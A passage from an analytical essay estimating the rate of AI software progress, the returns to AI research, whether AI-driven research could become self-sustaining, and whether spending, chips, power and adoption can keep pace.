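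GPT-4.5, which Mertens and colleagues use to represent the frontier in early 2025, scored 137. That was 12 points below o3, even though GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss. OpenAI gained 10 points over GPT-4o by pretraining a stronger model, and 22 by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model about as good as GPT-4o's. The 22 points may not have come from ideas alone, because reinforcement learning also takes compute, and OpenAI hasn't said how much it used for o3. But the comparison suggests that a study mainly of pretrained models missed the more productive way to improve them.

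### What wrong compute figures do to the estimates

Most studies of software progress use outside estimates of compute for at least some models. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. OpenAI hasn't published either number for GPT-4.5, so the compute figure for the study's main example of a frontier model depends on a guess.

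Overestimating training compute by the same factor for old and new models doesn't change the estimated growth rate, but overestimates that have become larger over time inflate it. Suppose models' gains over two years equal those from a 400-fold increase in effective compute. If public estimates show that training compute grew 25-fold, software must have improved 16-fold, or fourfold a year. But if the estimate for the newest model is five times too high, compute grew only fivefold. Software then improved 80-fold, or about ninefold a year, and compute's share of the gain drops from 54% to 27%.

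Random errors in compute estimates have the opposite effect. They make compute look like a poorer predictor of capability than it is, so a statistical fit attributes some of compute's effect to the release date and overstates software progress. Kaplan's statement suggests that estimates for recent Claude models are off in one direction, but it doesn't show whether estimates for older models or other companies are off by the same amount. The sixfold estimate from 2025 may therefore be too low, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

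Gundlach and colleagues, like Patel and Han, trained their models themselves, so they knew exactly how much compute they used. Errors in public estimates would affect only the step where Gundlach and colleagues convert compute into dates. However, these studies, which have the most reliable compute figures, also used the smallest models.

### What companies could publish

Pretraining loss alone can't show how much of the gain comes from computing power and how much from better methods and data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR commentator known as Tenobrus, who thinks better compute efficiency is a very large part of the recent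 acceleration in AI research.

A backlog of unapplied research could produce the same curve. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once, along with much more compute. This fits what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said about a model the company finished around March 2026. If gw is right, compute and methods both jumped at the same time, and the curve can't show how much each contributed.

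The most useful addition would be the training compute behind each point on these curves, split into pretraining, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data. Companies would also need to measure loss on the same text. OpenAI measured it on its own code, so its values can't be compared with Anthropic's.

Even complete figures of this kind would not account for inventions that help more at larger scale. To measure this effect, a company could repeat Patel and Han's experiment with its own secret methods and much larger models. It would train models of several sizes with last year's recipe and this year's, and swap the training data between the two recipes. If the new recipe cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every size, the gain comes from methods alone. If the factor keeps growing with size, part of the gain depends on having more compute. The largest of these runs could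 use 10²⁴ operations, 1% of a 10²⁶ run, and still be far bigger than anything in the public experiments.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data. Comparing new models with an old design such as an LSTM can make gains from greater scale look like new algorithmic progress, and frequent measurements would largely avoid this problem. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If that factor grows steadily between those sizes and training compute grows fivefold a year, the factor would rise by less than 5% in three months. Almost all the progress measured over those months would then come from new methods or better data.

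## Are new ideas getting harder to find faster than research effort grows?

Developers have kept software progress going by rapidly adding staff and chips. Sceptics take this as a warning that progress will slow when effort stops growing so quickly.

### What it took to keep Moore's law going

The best-known evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided the growth rate of each technology they studied by the number of people researching it, and called the result research productivity. Moore's law is their clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, or roughly 35% growth a year. By the end of that period, maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had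 therefore fallen by about 6.8% a year, or by half every decade.

Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity elsewhere, of about 5% a year in research on crop yields and on treating cancer and heart disease, and about 10% a year across a large sample of companies. They also found a decline in figures for the whole US economy, which include new fields, so the opening of new fields did not offset the declines in existing ones. Research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s while productivity growth slowed, so research productivity fell 41-fold.

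Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, question how much the US-wide figures prove. Research effort and productivity rose together so steadily that 67 years of data are only as useful as about three years for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder ideas. Erdil and colleagues couldn't statistically rule out that the number of researchers made no difference, and they think the other cases have similar problems. Few people believe research has no effect, but the data don't show how much of the decline comes from ideas getting harder to find.

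A fair comparison of AI research with chip design has to set each field's rate of improvement against its growth in effort, because AI software also improves much faster than chips did. Research productivity alone makes AI look far worse. By the same arithmetic, if effort grows fourfold a year and software progress stays at threefold, AI research productivity falls by 75% a year.

### Returns to research

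Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, proposed an equation in 1995 that makes this comparison possible. Applied to AI software, it is

$$\text{pace of software progress} = k \times A^{-\beta} \times R^{\lambda}$$

Here A is software efficiency, which doubles when reaching a given capability takes half as much training compute. R is research effort (labour and experiment compute combined), and k is a constant.

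The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the efficiency of a developer's methods halves the rate of further progress from the same effort. If β is zero, ideas don't get harder to find.

The exponent λ reflects the penalty for working in parallel, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, there is no penalty and twice the effort doubles the pace. The two researchers who each picked five ideas at random tested an average of 7.5 different ideas between them, so twice the effort gave 1.5 times the result, and λ is about 0.58.

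The pace stays constant only if the growth in effort exactly makes up for the rising difficulty. If efficiency grows at the rate g_A and effort at the rate g_R, this requires λg_R = βg_A, and therefore

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

The ratio r measures the returns to research. When r is 2, each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles efficiency twice. The formula gives r from two growth rates, without separate values for β and λ, as long as both rates have been steady.

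Suppose research effort grows fourfold a year. The growth rates are the logarithms of the yearly factors, so threefold software progress gives

$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 4} \approx 0.79$$

while sixfold progress gives ln 6 / ln 4, or about 1.29.

These two values are on opposite sides of 1, the threshold that determines whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI systems do the research. If they did all of it on a fixed number of chips, and research needed nothing else, doubling software efficiency would let the same chips do twice as much research. Assuming no parallel-work penalty, returns of 1.29 would make each doubling of efficiency take about 15% less time than the one before, because doubling research effort would more than double efficiency. With returns of 0.79, each doubling would take about 20% longer, so progress would gradually slow. Threefold and sixfold are both serious estimates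 of software progress, so the dispute about its rate also affects whether we should expect AI research to be able to speed itself up.

Under Moore's law, transistor counts grew by 35% a year while research effort grew by about 6.8%, so the returns to research by this measure were about 5. That is far above 1, even though ideas in chip design got much harder to find. For the US economy as a whole, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and effort by 5.15%, so the returns were about 0.27. The sceptics are probably right that ideas get harder to find in nearly every field, but that alone doesn't settle whether the returns in AI are above or below 1.

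### Estimates from other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns for five kinds of software. SAT solvers check whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest way to ship goods, under a set of limits. The table gives 90% ranges, with the range for chess calculated from its standard error.

| Kind of software | Returns to research | Range |
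|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

A field can progress slowly and still get high returns on research effort. The efficiency of computer vision doubled every nine months, while that of SAT solvers doubled only every two years. But the number of authors publishing on computer vision nearly doubled each year, while the number working on SAT solvers grew by about 8% a year. Extra effort therefore seems to have achieved more in SAT solvers.

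Except for chess, these estimates rest on very little data. Each uses a single average rate of progress and measures effort by counting authors, which leaves out computing power. If the computing power used for experiments grew faster than the author count, as it surely did in computer vision, then effort also grew faster than that count and the true returns were lower than estimated.

Chess has the best data and also shows how misleading the simple ratio can be. Volunteers improve the free program Stockfish by proposing changes and testing them in automated games. The number of daily tests grew by 23% a year and the program's efficiency by 55%, so the simple ratio puts returns at 2.4. Fitting Jones's equation to 255 measurements gave 0.83, about a third as much. The simple ratio assumes steady growth, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network.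 The fit also puts λ at 0.39, so doubling the number of tests raised the pace of improvement by only 31%. An error as large as the simple ratio's could move either estimate for AI, 0.79 or 1.29, across the threshold.

A newer collection of estimates, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), doesn't narrow the range much. The published central values it lists run from about 0.8 to 4. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate for language models is 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1.

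### How companies divide their research spending

Calculating the returns to AI research requires a single growth rate for research effort, but staff and chips grow at different rates. The usual solution is to weight each input's growth rate by its share of research spending. A company that spends well puts more money into whichever input helps most, until the last dollar spent on chips helps as much as the last dollar spent on staff. Each input's share of spending then equals its exponent in the production function.

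Companies publish very little about how they divide research spending between researchers and computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Ho and Whitfill similarly put computing at about two-thirds of research spending. Most of this computing goes into trying things out rather than final training runs, which by one estimate took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

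Staff used to matter more, at least in computer vision, the branch of AI with the best older data. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) compared vision models published between 2012 and 2021 by their performance, their compute and their authors' records. The results imply that a well-run laboratory should have spent 29 to 44% of its research budget on computing. That is well below two-thirds, but far above the share spent on equipment in most American science and engineering, which is usually less than 20%.

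The answer can depend on how staff and computing are weighted in the measure of research effort. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, and Tadepalli cites 3.7-fold growth in spending on computing. If staff gets a weight of one-third and computing two-thirds, effort grows about 3.2-fold a year. Threefold software progress then gives returns of 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. Counting only staff would give 1.3.

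The computing power that runs AI agents as research assistants has recently become an important third input. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started very small, and no company has published how large it is now. If it is now substantial, counting only staff and experiment compute greatly understates how fast research effort is growing, and the same software progress would imply lower returns to that effort.

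### Whether labour can stand in for chips

Spending shares describe how useful each input is at today's proportions. AI could change those proportions enormously, because a company might get a hundred times as much research labour without getting a hundred times as many chips for experiments. What happens then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and experiment compute. If the two have equal weight, research effort is

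$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2} E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the simpler production function with both exponents equal to one half. The table shows what happens when labour rises 100-fold and experiment compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
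| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2.58 | 35-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even a billion times the labour would only double research effort. Better planning lets a team get more out of its experiments, but only up to a point, after which the team has to wait for chips before it can test each new idea.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if AI systems could do all of a researcher's work. If σ is above 1, the returns to research must exceed 1, which is the familiar threshold. If σ is exactly 1, the returns must exceed 1 divided by labour's exponent, because only experiments can do some of the work. For example, if the exponent is one-third, the returns must be above 3. If σ is below 1, acceleration can't last unless ideas get easier to find as software improves,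 which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. These conditions apply to acceleration that continues indefinitely, and a company could still get a large temporary boost before reaching the limit.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to changing prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by using far more compute per employee, the two are easy to substitute. If they keep the same mix, neither can readily replace the other. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

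In the basic version of the model, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This means that when pay doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. On this evidence, abundant AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips quite well.

The second version counts experiments instead of operations. A researcher improving a frontier model may need to test ideas at close to its full size, so each experiment takes more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves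 nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because an operation got much cheaper relative to pay, while an experiment at frontier scale got more expensive, since models grew faster than computing prices fell. Companies put a growing share of their money into chips, which looks like a switch to the cheaper input if one counts operations, but like paying more for something they couldn't do without if one counts frontier experiments.

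The second estimate deserves less trust than its small standard error suggests. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same at every company in every year, so after adjusting for training compute, little variation remains for prices to explain. The assumption therefore nearly guarantees a result near zero. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The one-third ratio is also doubtful, because if final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, experiments took nine times as much compute as training.

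The first estimate has problems too. Its headcounts include people who don't do research, and much of its pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. Companies may also have bought more chips because they came to believe that larger models work, in which case the data are weak evidence about substitution. Besiroglu and colleagues found an elasticity very close to 1 in computer vision, using published models with known compute. Their data are better, but the models were tiny by current standards.

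### How much compute an innovation takes

Another way to judge the frontier-experiments theory is to look at how researchers found the methods in use today. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 innovations that went into training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

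About half of the 36 innovations needed no more than eight H100 chips or their equivalent. The Transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to train all their models, and they trained each one on a single machine with eight chips much weaker than an H100. Nine of the innovations took hardly any operations, because they only rearranged the same calculations. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware. For example, testing a method for spreading a model across many chips requires many chips, even if the test is short.

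Among innovations that took a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Computing gets cheaper much more slowly than that, so finding a new method is becoming more expensive. But training compute for frontier models grew about fivefold a year, so the typical experiment shrank by about half each year relative to the frontier. If researchers had to test their ideas at close to frontier scale, the two growth rates should be similar. The truth probably lies between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, with experiments having to grow as models do, but less than proportionally.

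Barnett's figures are too low because they leave out failed experiments, much of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in a large model, and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret. For a company deciding whether to risk a billion-dollar training run on a new idea, confirming the idea may cost much more than finding it. Barnett also covers only pretraining, and reinforcement learning may need different kinds of experiments. If the trend continued until 2028, the median innovation that takes a meaningful amount of compute would need about 10²⁴ operations, about 25,000 times as many as the Transformer's inventors used.

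### When acceleration would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues combined these pieces into a condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff or chips. Three numbers, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

$$\text{returns to research} \times \text{gain in research effort per ECI point} \times \text{ECI points per unit of efficiency growth} > 1$$

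The calculation sets the returns to research at 1 because it assumes that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. It uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The gain per point therefore has to be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

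Suppose a new model scores one point higher and makes research 15% more productive. With returns of 1, software efficiency eventually becomes about 15% higher than it would have been, which is enough to raise the score by roughly one more point and repeat the process.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up programming at all. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had increased their output fourfold. Spread over 16 points, that is

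$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

per point. At 9%, a one-point improvement leads to a further gain of a little under 0.6 points, then about 0.3, and so on, adding up to about 2.3 points in all. AI would still make progress considerably faster, but the effect would die away unless something else kept pushing.

The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues point out that staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Experiments also need chips, so a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort less than fourfold. If labour's exponent is one-third, research effort rises only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

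The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold software progress, the lowest of the main estimates. If progress is sixfold and effort still triples, the returns are 1.6 and the threshold drops to about 9%, the same as their estimate of the actual gain. With tenfold progress, it drops to 7%. Their conclusion that AI progress had not yet become self-sustaining still looks right for the period they studied, but mainly because their 9% estimate of the actual gain is so generous.

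They also expect the gain per point to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which didn't help them. The average effect over the previous 16 points could therefore be much smaller than the effect of the latest ones.

Even if AI progress crossed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. Suppose half the cost of training comes from calculations that AI can make more efficient and half from a process it can't improve. Making the calculations free would only double overall efficiency. Some parts also have a natural limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. The spurt would continue only if AI became able to improve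 the other parts too.

### What newer evidence changes

Reports from Anthropic since the spring suggest that the gain per point is rising. By autumn 2026, staff were informally describing a twelvefold increase in output, three times the March figure. If the models they used improved by about seven points over that time, which is half a year's progress at the recent pace, the gain was about 17% per point, above the 15% threshold. But this estimate compares a survey with informal remarks, and it again treats labour as the only input to research. With labour's exponent at one-third, the gain is only about 5% per point.

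METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed either, since the company was also adding chips.

Tadepalli's paper, published in October, challenges a different part of the argument. Jones's equation treats research effort as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and asks whether any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, AI must both become capable of a growing share of research tasks and become more efficient, so that the same chips do more of the tasks it has already mastered.

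If AI gets more efficient without learning new tasks, the tasks that still need people delay the rest of the work. But as AI learns new tasks, a fixed number of chips has to be divided among more of them, so AI also has to become more efficient. The slower of these two improvements therefore determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability at 3.45 and for efficiency at 1.07. The capability figure relies on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. He gets the efficiency figure by dividing yearly efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold by growth in laboratory staff of about 2.4-fold. The 95% interval for this figure is 0.45 to 2.52.

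When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of runaway progress, because the result depends on which published estimates he chose and how he weighted them. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. Lasting acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

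Tadepalli acknowledges a large gap in the model, which includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power for their experiments. If effort in the efficiency calculation included experiment compute and grew 3.2-fold a year, the returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.8. The model also uses an elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour taken mostly from models of the wider economy, because nobody has estimated it for AI research.

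The newer evidence therefore makes self-sustaining acceleration look closer than it did in September, mainly because AI seems to be helping researchers more with each new model. It remains largely unclear whether the need to run experiments would slow that acceleration. Kaplan's December statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains suggests higher returns to research, but only if research effort didn't also grow faster.

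### An experiment to measure substitution

A company could measure the elasticity directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing how much progress they make. Because the amounts are random, the results wouldn't depend on why the company normally gives some teams more chips than others. That dependence is a serious weakness of the historical data.

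Such an experiment would be expensive, so they propose two cheaper versions. In one, AI agents take the place of human researchers. In the other, managers estimate how much more progress their teams would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

The survey is flawed because different elasticities predict similar results when staff doubles. With equal weights in the production function, research effort rises 1.33-fold if the elasticity is 0.5, 1.41-fold if it is 1, and 1.46-fold if it is 2. No manager could tell these apart by intuition, and even a real experiment would need a great many teams to do so. The differences are clear only when the proportions change a lot. With 100 times the labour, research effort rises 2-fold, 10-fold and 30-fold respectively. AI agents are therefore better suited to such an experiment, since a company can run a hundred times as many agents for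 a week but can't hire a hundred times as many people.

Taking compute away would be even cheaper. A team with its usual staff but only a tenth of its usual experiment compute should produce 18% as much as before if the elasticity is 0.5, 32% if it is 1 and 43% if it is 2. Teams would need some time to adapt, because they have had little reason to practise the careful planning that replaces experiments.

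To tell which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is right, the company would also have to vary the size of the model the teams are trying to improve. Some teams would look for better ways to train a small model and others a large one, with equal staff and equal total compute for experiments. If the large-model teams found far fewer improvements that worked at full size, experiments would have to grow along with frontier models, and AI labour alone couldn't keep progress accelerating for long. If both groups did about equally well, ideas tested on small models would carry over to large ones, and a shortage of chips would be much less of an obstacle.

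## Can spending, chips and power keep growing?

How well labour can replace chips matters most if the supply of chips stops keeping up with what developers want. With training compute growing fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar only 1.49-fold, on Epoch AI's figures, spending on the largest training runs has to grow each year, other things equal, by a factor of

$$\frac{5}{1.49} \approx 3.4$$

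The capital budgets of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which pay for much of the world's AI hardware, rose about 1.8-fold in 2026. If these budgets and spending on the largest training runs kept growing at the same rates, the runs' share of the budgets would grow 1.9-fold each year and 12-fold over four years.

Developers can enlarge their training runs for a while by giving them a larger share of their chips, because that share is still small. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training usually achieves around 40% of that. At that rate, all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have repeated Grok 4's training run, the largest known, in about eight days. Most of a developer's chips do other things, so its total computing power is the tighter limit.

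### How much room developers have left

Developers can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest developers had at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company.

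| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. By then manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers had 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the developers' share was 51%.

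OpenAI and Anthropic are the two fastest-growing companies. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth in Anthropic's computing spending at fourfold a year. In its May 2026 essay on compute shares, Epoch AI considers a simple case in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. If all five developers started with 38% and grew at the same rate, they would hold all of the world's AI compute in about 3.4 years, in the spring of 2029.

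According to a forecast in the newsletter The AI Corner, two companies will control most usable compute by the end of 2028. The forecast assumes that their power capacity triples every year while the world's doubles. Starting from a 20% share, that would give them 68% after three years. But OpenAI itself expects slower growth, to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, for example, would mean growing 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

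Growth would probably slow well before developers had all the chips. Long-term contracts cover much of the remaining capacity, and Google and Meta earn a great deal of money from using chips to choose posts and advertisements, so each additional share should cost developers more than the last.

Once developers can't increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Fourfold growth would then require capital spending to rise 4 / 1.49, or about 2.7-fold, every year. If the world spends $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2027, it would have to spend $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is more than half the current annual output of the US economy. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

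Even growth of 1.8-fold a year can't last long, since it would bring spending to almost $6 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had doubled as a share of US output by early 2026, from 0.7% to 1.4%. An economy can absorb a few more doublings, but not one every year or so for a decade.

### The money is getting tighter

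The companies that build most data centres used to pay for them out of current profits, but this is getting harder. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they invested more than their operations brought in. Microsoft was the exception among the five largest spenders. It generated almost $183 billion from operations in its latest financial year, slightly more than the roughly $170 billion it plans to invest in 2026.

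A company that already invests all the cash it generates can raise its spending only as fast as its cash flow grows, unless it borrows or sells shares. Lenders and shareholders therefore have more say over AI spending than they did two years ago.

Much of the future spending is already under contract. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026) reports Bloomberg's count of commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for leases that haven't started, some of which run for 30 years. Spread evenly over 15 years, these leases would cost about $87 billion a year. Because the commitments span many years and include some orders unrelated to data centres, the total is a poor guide to any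 one year's spending.

These commitments make a sudden stop in spending less likely, because the companies would owe much of the money anyway, but they also make a later fall more painful. Oracle's free cash flow was the first to turn negative, and the company doesn't expect it to be positive again until 2028.

OpenAI is in a weaker position than the companies that own the data centres. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below internal expectations. The company expects to use $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years at that rate. It has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering the amount and its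 target valuation.

OpenAI has promised to buy far more computing than it can pay for today, so three years of cash is a less comfortable reserve for it than for most companies. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, puts OpenAI's reported commitments at about $750 billion through the end of the decade. If revenue grew 60% a year from its current rate, four years of revenue would almost exactly cover that amount, leaving nothing for salaries. OpenAI needs revenue to grow at least that fast, or investors to keep covering the difference.

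Two months of flat revenue at OpenAI are weak evidence about demand for AI in general. The company's revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The stall followed a poorly received model, while Google's newest model was gaining users and Anthropic's sales had been growing quickly, so some of the missing revenue probably went to competitors. The stall matters more as a warning that one bad release can upset the finances of a company with such large fixed commitments.

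Share prices fell sharply several times that autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5%, leaving it nearly 12% below its record close of 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 9% that day, and another 8% on 4 December after the news about OpenAI.

These falls are easy to over-interpret. The December drop also followed a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive. A company with plenty of cash can ignore its share price for a long time, but one that borrows to build data centres can't. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) notes that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record in November. CoreWeave rents out AI computing capacity, and higher borrowing costs directly reduce how much it can afford to build.

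### Buildings, power and memory

Spending more money can't shorten construction much. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so developers have already started most of the sites that will power their chips through 2028. If investors hesitated today, the effects would appear mainly after 2028.

OpenAI's history shows how much power the trend requires. Its compute grew about 17-fold in two years, while its electrical capacity grew 9.5-fold, so better chips gave it about 1.34 times as much compute per watt each year. At that rate, fivefold yearly growth in compute needs 3.7-fold yearly growth in power. If OpenAI's forecast for 2027 means 12 gigawatts, its compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year, somewhat less than the fourfold yearly growth of 2024 and 2025. Compute could grow faster if newer chips save more power than their predecessors did.

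The largest single sites are growing more slowly still. Colossus 2 in Memphis has computing power equal to about 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which is 2.5 times as much in 14 months. A developer that wanted to increase the size of its training runs fivefold a year would have to train for longer or split a run between distant sites.

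Local opposition has become a serious obstacle in the United States. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, links the November fall in tech stocks to elections two days earlier in which voters overwhelmingly rejected data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US capacity expected to open in 2028. If capacity would otherwise have doubled that year, losing 30% of the additions would slow growth to 1.7-fold, which is far from a halt. Developers could also build more in other countries.

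Memory chips are scarce too. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large quantities, and a new memory factory takes years to build. A shortage makes AI systems more expensive, so each dollar buys less performance. If performance per dollar improved 1.3-fold a year instead of 1.49-fold, spending on the largest runs would have to grow 3.8-fold a year to keep up the trend.

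### What slow adoption would do to revenue

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but to change society much more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that the pace of that change will depend more on people and organisations than on the models' capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out how to shorten such delays.

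In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view at greater length. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy, but with the usual delays. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and work around many small motors.

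Slow adoption could hurt AI developers even if customers eventually valued AI just as much. Suppose revenue is now 5% of what it will be once every organisation uses AI fully, and adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve. The table shows revenue as a share of that final level under quick and slow adoption. The ratio of adopted to remaining demand quadruples each year in the quick case and doubles in the slow case.

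| Year | Quick adoption | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 17% | 10% |
| 2 | 46% | 17% |
| 3 | 77% | 30% |
| 4 | 93% | 46% |

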